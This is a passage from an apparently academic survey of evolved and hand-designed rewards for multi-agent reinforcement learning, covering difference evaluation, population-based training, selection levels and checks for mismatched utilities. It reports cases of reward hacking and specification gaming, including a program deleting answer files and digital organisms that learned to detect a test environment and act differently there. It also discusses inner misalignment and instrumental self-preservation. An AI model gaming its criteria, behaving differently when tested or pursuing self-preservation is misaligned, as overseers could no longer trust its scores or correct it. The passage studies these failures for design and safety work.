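### When one agent's absence is a poor test

The difference evaluation measures each agent's contribution separately, so it can miss the value of agents that are useful only together. Suppose a site needs two rovers at once. A rover that goes there alone adds nothing, so it gets no credit and has no reason to wait for a partner. If three rovers go, each still gets zero, because any two would have been enough. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses this harder version of the rover problem as a benchmark. One remedy, D++, adds imaginary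 copies of an agent to test whether more agents like it would have helped.

The remaining agents may also react to a removal. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents examine regions of an image and another combines their findings into a report. Rewards based on removing one regional agent's output gave slightly worse clinical results than a single shared reward. The paper attributes this to the combining agent partly making up for the missing text, under conditions it never encountered in training. The change in reward then depends on how well the combining agent copes as well as on what the removed agent contributed.

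Exact subtraction, however, still works well with modern learners. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates eight firefighting agents: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. The simulator can replay any step without one agent's intervention, using the same random draws for the fire's spread. The difference in burning becomes that agent's reward. Over eight random seeds, the typical burn score was 20.9 per cent with this reward, compared with 26.6 per cent with a shared reward. In all eight matched pairs of runs, it also beat a local reward for treating cells on or beside the fire.

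Many tasks have no simulator that can rewind, so researchers often train a network to estimate each agent's contribution. In Moghaddasi's test, agents that learned from such estimates did no better than agents that learned from the shared reward. The networks predicted the team's results accurately, but their estimates of the credit for single actions were 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay. So a designer who can't calculate what the group would score without a given agent can't assume that an estimate is an adequate substitute.

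The same subtraction now appears in other kinds of teams. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies it to pairs of language models in which one reasons and the other answers. *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment* (2026) uses it as the fitness of neural networks that evolve together and act as an ensemble.

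### Evolving the rewards of a team: Capture the Flag

Knowing how a group is scored isn't always enough to give each agent a usable utility. In the video game Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry the other's flag to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions before the result, and agents that received only this result as a reward learned nothing.

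Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave each of their 30 agents its own weights on 13 game events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a teammate make a capture. They set the sign of each weight by hand, drew its starting size at random between 0.1 and 10, and then used evolution to adjust the size.

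The agents played in teams of two with changing partners, and each learned from game events using its own reward weights. The system periodically used Elo ratings, based on the agents' results, to estimate how likely two copies of one agent were to beat two copies of another. If an agent's estimated chance of winning was too low, it copied the better agent's policy and weights. Each copied weight then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent. This method, called population-based training, changes settings while learning continues, so agents inherit what others have learned as well as their rewards. Mutation only multiplied the weights and could not change their sign, so no agent could evolve a penalty for capturing flags.

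The weights changed as agents improved during training, which a fixed hand-designed reward can't do. Early on, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for opponents capturing a flag doubled.

The final agents won more often than strong human players, but they also had a new kind of memory that worked at two speeds. A separate test makes it easier to see what the evolved rewards contributed. In this test, two copies of an agent collected flags without opponents:

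| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| The game's own points as reward, trained against itself | 9 |
| The game's own points as reward, trained in a population | 14 |
| Evolved reward, trained in a population | 23 |
| Evolved reward and two-speed memory | 37 |

Replacing the game's points with evolved rewards raised the number of flags collected from 14 to 23. This is good evidence that the weights mattered, although collecting flags without opponents is only part of the game.

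*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to simulated football with two players a side. Its 32 agents evolved a weight and a separate discount factor for each part of the reward, so an agent could value goals far in the future but smaller events only in the near term. Match results determined which agents were selected. Over time, the agents' rewards shifted from simple individual bonuses towards winning, and their behaviour changed from chasing the ball to cooperating. Bai and colleagues point out that population-based training favours whatever performs best now and may discard "late bloomers". Later versions add subpopulations to protect them.

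Language models can now do part of this work. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used one to revise the rewards of two simulated cooks. In one kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. The game's built-in bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot goes only to the cook who puts it there. With this bonus, the cooks didn't learn to cooperate, but they did when they split the same kind of bonus equally. The language model did better when it also received measurements of which actions a reward favoured or how the reward divided credit.

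Sharing a score held back the rovers because thirty of them work mostly in parallel, which makes each one's contribution hard to detect in the total. It helped the cooks because neither can deliver a soup alone. Removing either cook would lose the whole delivery, so a difference evaluation would give both of them full credit for it.

### When cooperation costs the agent that cooperates

Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so selecting agents by their team's results doesn't set them against each other. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) studied two games where an agent can gain at the group's expense. In Cleanup, five agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other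 apples, so agents that pick everything quickly destroy the apple supply.

Each agent's reward is its ordinary points plus the output of a small reward network. The inputs are running totals of what each of the five agents has recently earned, with older earnings gradually fading:

eⱼ ← 0.975 eⱼ + agent j's points at this step

If f is the list of these five totals, with the agent's own first, the network's output is

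u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Evolution sets the network's 14 numbers. The network can make an agent enjoy or dislike other agents' success, but it has no term for cleaning or for leaving apples on the tree.

At first, every agent in a population of 50 had its own reward network, and selection copied the agents that had individually earned the most points. When groups were mixed at random, agents in Cleanup did no better than agents without a reward network, and the group's total fell to about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better than agents without one.

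An invented example with five agents in an orchard shows why. Each agent can either pick 10 apples from a standing supply or clean. Each agent that cleans makes 20 more apples grow, which all five agents share equally.

| Cleaners | Apples for each cleaner | Apples for each other agent | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 60 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 70 |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 90 |
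| 5 | 20 | – | 100 |

An agent that starts to clean gives up 10 apples and gets back 4, so it loses 6 no matter how many others are cleaning, while the group as a whole gains 10. A reward network that makes its owner clean therefore lowers the owner's fitness, and selection removes it, even though every agent would get twice as many apples if they all had such a network.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One grouped agents that had recently cooperated about the same amount. This worked well because cleaners shared their apples with other cleaners. In the invented orchard, a group of cleaners would get 20 apples each and a group of non-cleaners only 10. But grouping without reward networks did no better than the baseline. It also requires an accurate measure of cooperation, which somebody has to define for each game.

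The other remedy puts agents' policies and reward networks in separate populations. Each game uses five policies, one per player, and a single reward network shared by all five. A policy's fitness is its own player's points, while the reward network's fitness is the total for all five. The same network is paired with many different policies, so it can't succeed by suiting only one of them. Cleaning no longer puts a reward network at a disadvantage, because no player in the game has a more selfish one.

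With shared reward networks, randomly mixed groups did as well as groups sorted by cooperation. They also did as well as agents trained with an earlier hand-designed reward based on aversion to inequality, so evolution matched the result of weights that researchers had found by grid search. Evolution worked less well when the reward networks' inputs were agents' predictions of future points instead of their recent earnings, probably because those predictions are poor early in training.

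Evolution produced different utilities in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended near zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to react when others took too much. A designer might not have guessed this difference, but Wang and colleagues still chose the group's total reward as the measure of fitness and gave every agent perfect knowledge of everyone's earnings.

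Both games are still hard for agents that don't share an evolved utility. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested leading language models in open-ended versions of the two games, and none fully solved either. In most models' groups, fewer agents cleaned as trials went on, while the rest picked apples and relied on those still cleaning. The agents saw only their own apple rewards, so they may not have realised how much these rewards depended on cleaning.

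### Choosing the level of selection

Evolutionary search can produce opposite utilities in an orchard with the same rules. Concern for one's own apples spreads when selection compares individuals in mixed groups, while concern for everyone's apples spreads when it compares shared reward networks by the group's total. The designer chooses between these outcomes by deciding what the search copies and whose results count as its fitness.

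Selection on individuals is enough when an agent's interests match the group's. For Bailey's Ents, for example, ignoring coins helped both each Ent and the population. Muszyński and colleagues instead selected on a joint result, how long the two Pong players kept the ball in play, and got a cooperative reward.

Selection on teams favours cooperation within a team, but not necessarily between teams. If two orchards competed and only the one with more apples survived, a team could win by growing more apples or by ruining its rival's trees. The Capture the Flag agents' growing penalty for opposing captures is a mild example, since it gave them more reason to stop their opponents from scoring. A designer who wants agents to treat other teams well too has to include those teams' outcomes in the score.

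How a group's fitness is defined also matters. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) evolved groups of simple rules and scored each group either by the sum of its members' fitness or by its fittest member. The best rule reached a median fitness of 48.5 with the sum and 149 with the fittest member. Scoring by the fittest member let weak members survive alongside a strong one, which kept more variety for later generations. The comparison favours this method, because the results are also judged by the fittest rule. A designer who needs every agent to do well would want to score groups by the sum, or even by the weakest member. According to *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), the details of biologists' models also affect whether cooperation lasts when selection acts on both individuals and groups.

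Selection can also act on genes, which allows degrees of cooperation between selfishness and full teamwork. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, derive such a utility, as Abrantes and colleagues did, instead of evolving it. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus everyone else's, each multiplied by the two agents' kinship score, h. If helping costs the helper c and gives the other agent b, it pays when

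h × b > c

This is Hamilton's rule from biology. In a simulation of 64 agents with six genes each, learners with this reward cooperated with partners whose similarity to them was above roughly the predicted threshold, while learners without it never cooperated.

An agent can cooperate with two others that don't cooperate with each other, so the resulting alliances don't have to form teams. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the agent it helps gains 2, so that an agent helps anyone who shares more than half its genes. An agent with genes 111111 shares four of six with 111100 and four with 001111, so it cooperates with both. But those two share only two genes with each other, so they don't cooperate.

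An evolved utility may also work well only in groups like the one it evolved in. Wang and colleagues' reward networks succeeded in groups where every player had the same network. In the invented orchard, an agent that evolved to clean in such a group would get 20 apples there, but only 4 among four agents that never clean, which would get 14 each.

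## Checking what the evolved utility makes agents pursue

An agent that did well in the search may still pursue something its designer doesn't want, and the designer can't tell this from its score. In the world with the burrow, meadow and thicket, a utility that gives a reward of 1 in the meadow and 0 elsewhere would score the same as those of agents B and D, even though it doesn't depend on food or damage.

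### Three gaps

What a designer wants and what an agent does can come apart in three places:

| Gap | What it separates | How it shows itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion gap | The designer's wishes and the selection criterion | Agents score well, but the designer dislikes what they do | The designer wants healthy agents but selects for food, and B ends its life with 116 points of damage |
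| Utility gap | The criterion and the evolved utility | Newly trained agents earn plenty of reward but score badly | Damage in the thicket starts to heal overnight, but B stays in the meadow and misses most of the food |
| Policy gap | The utility and the trained policy | An agent earns little reward by its own utility | The meadow and thicket trade places after B has stopped learning, and B walks to where the meadow used to be |

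*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that fits the policy gap. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the red objects. In that case, the agent has learned to pursue red things even though the reward function correctly rewarded reaching doors.

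A designer can tell a policy gap from a utility gap by training a new agent with the same utility in the changed world. The gap is in the old policy if the new agent scores well, and in the utility if the new agent scores badly while earning plenty of reward.

A utility gap can also reopen after selection has narrowed it. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when agents evolve together, each agent's environment includes the behaviour of all the others. The best reward function therefore changes as the population changes, and evolution may never settle on one.

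### Exploited criteria

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of simulated evolution that surprised the people running it. Many involve a criterion gap. For example, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that briefly moved fast by falling over. Letting each creature settle before scoring began fixed the problem.

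Closing one loophole can open another. Petr Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some tall towers scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot high into the air. They scored nearly ten times as high without jumping.

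Software tests have similar loopholes. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by how many tests they pass. The tests for one sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed. In another project, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and other candidates perfect scores.

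Sometimes the criterion is sound but the environment lets a useless rule score well. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to eat every other object, regardless of what it was. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how varied such exploits are but not how often they happen. In most of the stories, bodies, programs or networks evolved directly. When utilities evolve instead, an exploit can spread only if some utility leads agents to learn it. The EvoNav robot from 2026 collided less but got in people's way more, a milder example of a criterion gap in a search for rewards.

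### The best of 100 candidates

Even a sound criterion gives inflated scores if luck affects them. Suppose that a search tests 100 utilities once each. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Luck adds an error to each score, which also averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

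measured score of the winner = 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5

Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score:

true quality of the winner = 3.5 × 1² / (1² + 1²) = 1.8

The winner is still much better than average, but half of its apparent lead is luck. If the designer trains new agents with the winning utility, their scores will average 1.8, because the new errors average zero. Metoyer's best candidate also scored lower in this kind of test.

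The inflation grows with the size of the search. It averages 1.1 for the best of 10 candidates and 2.3 for the best of 1,000. Testing each candidate several times reduces it, but leaves fewer candidates for the same computation. These are the averages for 100 training runs:

| Candidates | Runs for each | Winner's measured score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
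| 25 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

When luck affects scores this much, a designer can cut the number of candidates to a quarter, lose almost no quality, and get a much more realistic score. If the designer retests the top ten and picks the best, luck has again influenced the choice, so the designer needs another set of runs to estimate how good the winner is.

Fresh runs don't reveal that candidates are exploiting a flaw in the criterion, such as counting height as jumping. If such a flaw, rather than luck, inflated the winner's score, the winner would score 3.5 in every retest because the flaw benefits the same candidates each time. Only a different measure, or a person watching the agents, would show that the winner's true score is 1.8.

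### Evolved motivation in three small worlds

The utility gap is easiest to study in a world small enough for researchers to list every state. Batali and Grundy built three such worlds, each with four actions and 16 states, numbered 0 to 15. Each state has a fitness of −1, 0 or +1, which counts toward an agent's score when it arrives there, but the agent never receives this number. To judge states, an agent that can learn has only an inherited evaluation network, which rates each state between 0 and 1 and stays fixed for life.

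The agents had three designs:

- A direct agent has a network that picks an action for each state, and the evaluation of the resulting state trains that network.
- A predicting agent learns to predict how well each action's result will rate, and usually picks the action with the highest prediction.
- A modelling agent learns to predict the next state itself, then uses the evaluation network to rate the predicted states.

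Each design also had a version that couldn't learn, which makes six architectures. Populations of 60 agents evolved for at least 200 generations, with ten runs for each combination of world and architecture. These are the average fitness scores after 200 generations in the world called small-world, where a round of practice takes an agent through every state once:

| Design | No learning | 100 rounds | 500 rounds |
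|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Predicting | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Modelling | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Learning helped direct and modelling agents in small-world, but it gave no design a significant advantage in the other two worlds. Learners start at a disadvantage because their mistakes while learning count towards their score. Learning helps when it splits a hard problem into two easier ones, with evolution finding which states are good and the learner finding which actions lead to them. In small-world, both of these problems are fairly simple, while working out the right action for each state directly is harder.

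The evolved evaluations were also most accurate in small-world. The last column below gives their correlation with true fitness for direct agents with 100 rounds of learning, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| World | What an action does | Fitness of a state | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | Flips one of the four binary digits of the state's number | +1 with two 1s, 0 with fewer, −1 with more | 0.25 |
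| Mod-inc | Adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number | Repeats −1, 0, +1 | 0.4 |
| Small-world | Adds 1, 2 or 3, depending on the state and the action | +1 for multiples of 4, −1 for the number after each, 0 otherwise | Just over 0.7 |

Batali and Grundy describe the successful evaluations as fairly accurate in their introduction and as not very accurate in their conclusion. Both descriptions are reasonable because the accuracy varied so much between worlds.

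The errors were systematic. One direct agent in small-world gave high ratings to all four beneficial states and low ratings to all four harmful ones, but it also gave high ratings to three neutral states: 2, 10 and 14. State 12 shows how this could help:

| Action in state 12 | Next state | True fitness | Evolved rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 3 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 |

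The direct agent's learning rule treats an action as correct if the next state's rating is above 0.5, and as incorrect otherwise. If the evaluation network rated harmful states 0, neutral states 0.5 and beneficial states 1, the rule would treat neutral results the same as harmful ones. Every action in state 12 would then count as incorrect, and the agent would have no correct action to learn. The evolved network's overrating of state 14 compensates for this, so the agent learns action 1 and stays out of state 13.

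After learning, this agent's preferred actions never led to a harmful state, and they reached a beneficial state from 10 of the 12 states where that was possible. In the other two, states 7 and 11, it chose neutral states that it overrated. By a rough count, those two choices lost the agent 2 points of fitness per round, while the distortion gained it about 1.25 points compared with choosing at random in states 0, 8 and 12. Batali and Grundy conclude that distorted evaluations have advantages over accurate ones, but they base this on tracing individual agents' choices. They didn't test whether an agent would do worse if an accurate evaluation replaced its evolved one.

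Part of the distortion may exist only because evolution found a simple rule that was good enough. The agent's evaluation network rated every even-numbered state highly except 6, and every odd-numbered state poorly. A predicting agent evolved almost the same ratings, although its learner can use finer differences and needs the distortion less. A network can recognise an even number from a single binary digit, and rating all even numbers highly would give a correlation of 0.71 with fitness, which is about where the populations levelled off.

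Modelling agents had a stranger distortion. One agent's model nearly always predicted a state numbered 8 or higher, whatever the actual next state. This merged the 16 states into 8 pairs, such as 0 and 8, whose members have the same fitness. The agent therefore had less to learn and still often chose well, although most of its predictions were wrong. Over the generations, the agents became fitter while their models became slightly less accurate, as the two networks evolved to suit each other's errors.

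Batali and Grundy also ran simulations in which agents inherited their evaluation network but had to learn all their behaviour. Fitness fell, but predicting agents evolved more accurate evaluations than before. This supports the shielding effect that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe, in which good instincts protect a bad evaluation from selection.

### The argument from human evolution

Humanity is the usual example of a utility gap in discussions of AI alignment. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people want things like food, company and freedom from pain, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to argue that selecting a system for one objective needn't produce a system that pursues it. They warn that the analogy doesn't hold up under close scrutiny, and rely instead on a more general argument.

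They consider a training process that searches for a system with good results and finds one that itself searches for good actions. If θ stands for the system's parameters and π for its policy, then

```
θ*   =  arg max over θ of  E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ  =  arg max over π of  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

The training process picks the parameters θ by the base objective, O_base, while the system picks its policy by its own inner objective, O_mesa. O_mesa affects the O_base score only through the policy it produces, so if two inner objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, selection can't favour one over the other.

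Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect the two objectives to differ, and three of them apply directly to evolved utilities:

- Several objectives may fit the training environment equally well. If pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, an agent that values button presses behaves just like one that values light. Agents B and D tied for the same reason.
- A substitute objective can save the agent work. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes that calculation unnecessary, much as a reward for opening boxes spared agents in the boxes experiment from discovering that boxes matter.
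- A substitute may be simpler to encode, as the preference for even numbers was in small-world.

A substitute does harm when it no longer correlates with the criterion. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that values the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. The robot cleans well until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

Agents that evolved in a simulated ecosystem were produced by a form of natural selection, so one argument that AI systems won't develop drives for dominance doesn't apply to them. *The Selfish Machine* attributes this argument to Zador and LeCun: AI systems won't develop such drives, because natural selection didn't produce them. A separate reply to the argument, for which the paper cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 work among others, is instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself, since it can't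 achieve the goal otherwise.

### Whether the analogy holds

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution provides little evidence about AI training. Evolution works through two nested loops. Each brain starts afresh and learns for a lifetime, at perhaps 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, before evolution takes one small step. Developers of large AI models mostly train a single model in a single loop. Pope also argues that modern people, because they learned their behaviour in the modern world, are more like products of a second training run in a new environment than like a trained system in unfamiliar surroundings.

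This is a good objection to using human evolution as evidence about ordinary AI training, but it doesn't apply to searches for evolved utilities. These searches have the two loops Pope describes. Each lifetime starts with a new learner, and the outer loop doesn't correct that learner while it trains. Pope calls the mismatch between genetic fitness and human values an easily predicted consequence of such a process. By this reasoning, a designer who evolves utilities should expect a utility gap.

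The two failures differ in whether the agent was retrained. The B that ignores the healed thicket is a new agent that learned in the new world, so its failure resembles the human case. The agent that heads for red objects is still using a policy it learned before it was deployed somewhere new. An argument about the policy gap in large AI models can start from this second kind of failure and doesn't need evolution.

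Another objection is that reward isn't necessarily a goal. Many learning methods use reward only to make the actions that preceded it more likely, and the finished agent needn't want reward or even represent it. This depends on the agent's design. A modelling agent uses its evaluation network every time it acts, so that network is much closer to being its goal. A direct agent in small-world doesn't use its evaluation network to make choices once it has finished learning, so its evolved utility shows what it was rewarded for during learning, and only tests of behaviour can show what it pursues.

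*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the example, arguing that human intelligence enormously increased our species' reproductive success. This is a fair point about results so far, but it doesn't show that people value genetic fitness. Similarly, B scored as well as any agent in the original world, and its utility gap had no effect until the world changed.

In experiments with evolved utilities, unlike in human history, researchers know both the criterion and the utility exactly, can change either, and can run evolution again. So far, the experiments show that utility gaps are common under two nested loops and that a gap can improve an agent's score when the agent has limits. They are weak evidence about how large or dangerous such gaps would be in capable systems, because an agent that chooses among four actions in 16 states has few ways to do anything unexpected.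 They are even weaker evidence about models trained in a single loop.

### A sequence of checks

Once a utility has kept its lead in fresh runs, the next check is to train new agents with it in changed environments. The most informative changes are those that separate utilities with identical scores. This table shows where agents with three different utilities would settle, if each agent learned afresh in each world:

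| World | 0.8 × food − 0.4 × damage | 0.5 × food − 0.5 × damage | 1 in the meadow, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Meadow | Meadow | Meadow |
| Thicket does 6 points of damage a day instead of 10 | Thicket | Meadow | Meadow |
| Meadow and thicket exchange their food and damage | Thicket | Thicket | Meadow |
| No food anywhere | Burrow | Burrow | Meadow |

In the second world, the agent with the first utility dies on day 37 after eating 169 units of food, while the other two eat 202. In the third world, the agent that values the meadow itself dies there on day 24. The designer should also run the original trained policies in each new world without further learning, because this exposes a policy gap.

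The next check keeps the utility and changes the learning algorithm. Agent A, with weights of 0.9 on food and 0.1 on harm, settled in the thicket because its learner compared single days. A learner that added up the reward for the rest of the agent's life would estimate about 160 points from the meadow and 63 from the thicket, so it would choose the meadow. Agent C would stay in the burrow with either learner, so its utility is the cause. If a utility works with only one learner, it probably compensates for that learner's weaknesses, and it could become harmful when somebody improves the learner.

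Removing one component at a time shows which parts of the utility matter. The designer sets one weight to zero and trains a new agent, because changing the utility of a direct agent that has finished learning would have no effect. Without its harm weight, for example, agent B would move to the thicket, as agent A did. If two components do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, so it helps to remove related components together. Removing every component gives a useful baseline, because an agent may score well with no reward at all, as the agent selected for losing at Pong did.

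Next, the designer can examine the utility itself. If it has weighted components, the designer can multiply each weight by the range of its component. B's harm weight is half its food weight, but a day in the thicket adds 4 points for food and subtracts 4 for damage, so the two matter equally there. If the utility is a neural network, the designer can calculate the total reward it gives each of many recorded lifetimes and plot these totals against the criterion. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar plot by Ibarz and colleagues, in which departures from a steady rise suggest a mismatch.

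Readers can misinterpret a utility if they ignore the rest of the agent. The modelling agent's evaluation network rated state 8 about 50 times as highly as state 0, but this apparently strong preference had no influence on the agent's behaviour because its model almost never predicted a state below 8.

The last check is to watch what agents do when they can't satisfy the criterion. In the world without food, only the agent that values the meadow itself still goes there, and it takes damage without gaining anything. The agents in the boxes experiment kept opening boxes that held no food, which showed that they had come to pursue opening boxes.

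These observations are reliable only if agents behave the same way in a test as elsewhere. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. The system moved each new mutant to a test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and not replicate there. When Ofria made the inputs match those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed by chance. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Designers should therefore keep watching agents in their normal environment after they have passed every test.

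## Choosing between an evolved and a hand-designed reward

An evolved reward can pass every check and still be the wrong choice, because a person might have written an equally good one for less. A designer has to weigh five things:

| | Hand-designed reward | Evolved reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly people's time | Mostly training runs |
| Performance | Limited by how many versions a person tries | Often higher after many trials, but luck or a flawed criterion can inflate the score |
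| Readability | The author can explain each term | People can read a weighted sum, but may not know why the search kept a term |
| Dependence on one learner | High if the author tuned it with one learner | High if the search used one learner |
| Who answers for the goal | Whoever wrote the reward | Whoever chose the selection criterion |

### Hand design is also a search

A person who writes a reward, watches the agent and then changes a number is running an outer loop by hand, with very few candidates. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom used trial and error, and observations of 30 experts at work. Eureka's designers cite the survey.

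Each expert had an hour to train the best possible agent in the Hungry-Thirsty domain, where an agent has to drink before it can eat. The expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The agent's score was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. On average, the experts tried 4.1 different rewards.

Just over half of the experts (53 per cent) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some positions of the food and water. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the 0.3 adds up step after step. Most experts (83 per cent) chose numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Nearly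 all of them rewarded or penalised more than the score did, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone.

The experts also fitted their rewards to the learner they were using. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the experts' rewards with three standard learners. For 15 of the 22 experts in this test, a reward they had abandoned clearly beat their final choice with at least one learner. In one case, the abandoned reward scored 138,092 over 5,000 episodes and the final one scored 1,031. The test is strict, because a typical expert had about three abandoned rewards, and a clear loss to any of them with any of the three learners counted against the final choice.

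A larger experiment without people gave similar results. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learner did with each, then changed the learner's discount factor and ranked them again. They compared the rankings by Kendall's correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs of rewards in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave τ = 0.07, so only about 53 or 54 per cent of pairs kept their order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For 107 expert-written rewards, the correlations between four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score averaged only ten runs, but 1,000 further runs confirmed the largest differences. One reward scored around 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,000 with 0.8.

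Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. The first specifies the task and is used to evaluate every agent. The second is a setting of the learner, which the designer can tune like a learning rate. Evolutionary search separates the selection criterion from the evolved reward in the same way, but the separation is useful even without an automatic search. They also suggest tuning the reward and the learner's other settings together, since a reward chosen first may suit only the original settings.

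### Where automatic design fails

Language models make their own mistakes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for nine grid puzzles and four robot tasks. They found three kinds of failure:

- In reward flooding, a small bonus at every step outweighs the reward for finishing. One agent earned 0.02 for each step forward, so it walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5 per cent of the time.
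- In other cases, the model misunderstood the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.
- More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

To repair these failures, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes and applied simple rules to the results. For example, if the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, they warned the model about reward hacking. The model then rewrote the reward, up to three times. In one run, the first draft gave 0.01 for every step the agent held a key, so holding it for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. Revisions removed this bonus, and success rose from 29 per cent in the first test to 99 per cent after full training.

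These are the success rates for five of the puzzles, in per cent, averaged over ten seeds:

| Puzzle | Task reward only | Hand-designed | Model's first draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| Key corridor | 11.7 | 29.2 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1 | 18.9 | 15.8 | 24.3 |
| Lava gap | 64.4 | 63.1 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 23.3 |

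The revised rewards beat the hand-designed ones by a wide margin only in the key corridor. In the last two puzzles, the task reward worked better alone than with additions from either a person or a language model.

Much of the repair came from advice that people had written. The revision prompt included a fixed list of common mistakes as well as the warnings. Without the warnings, success was 87.6 per cent on the key-and-door puzzle and 70.7 per cent in the key corridor. Removing the list as well lowered it to 68.6 and 11.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment before their first drafts. Revision still raised the average in five of the six combinations of model and puzzle, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. It therefore makes sense for a designer to improve the instructions before running more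 rounds of search.

The rules also raised false alarms on tasks that have no moment of success. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and staying up. Its recorded success rate was always zero, so the rules flagged reward hacking in every round, and the model removed useful parts of its reward. Agents with these rewards reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents given the environment's ordinary hand-designed reward and the same total number of episodes.

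### The best reward can change during training

A reward for moving towards a handle may help a robot that can't yet reach it, but distract the robot once it should be pulling. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, argue that a reward's usefulness therefore depends on how competent the policy already is. To test this, they copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly with a different reward, and compared the copies on the same task score.

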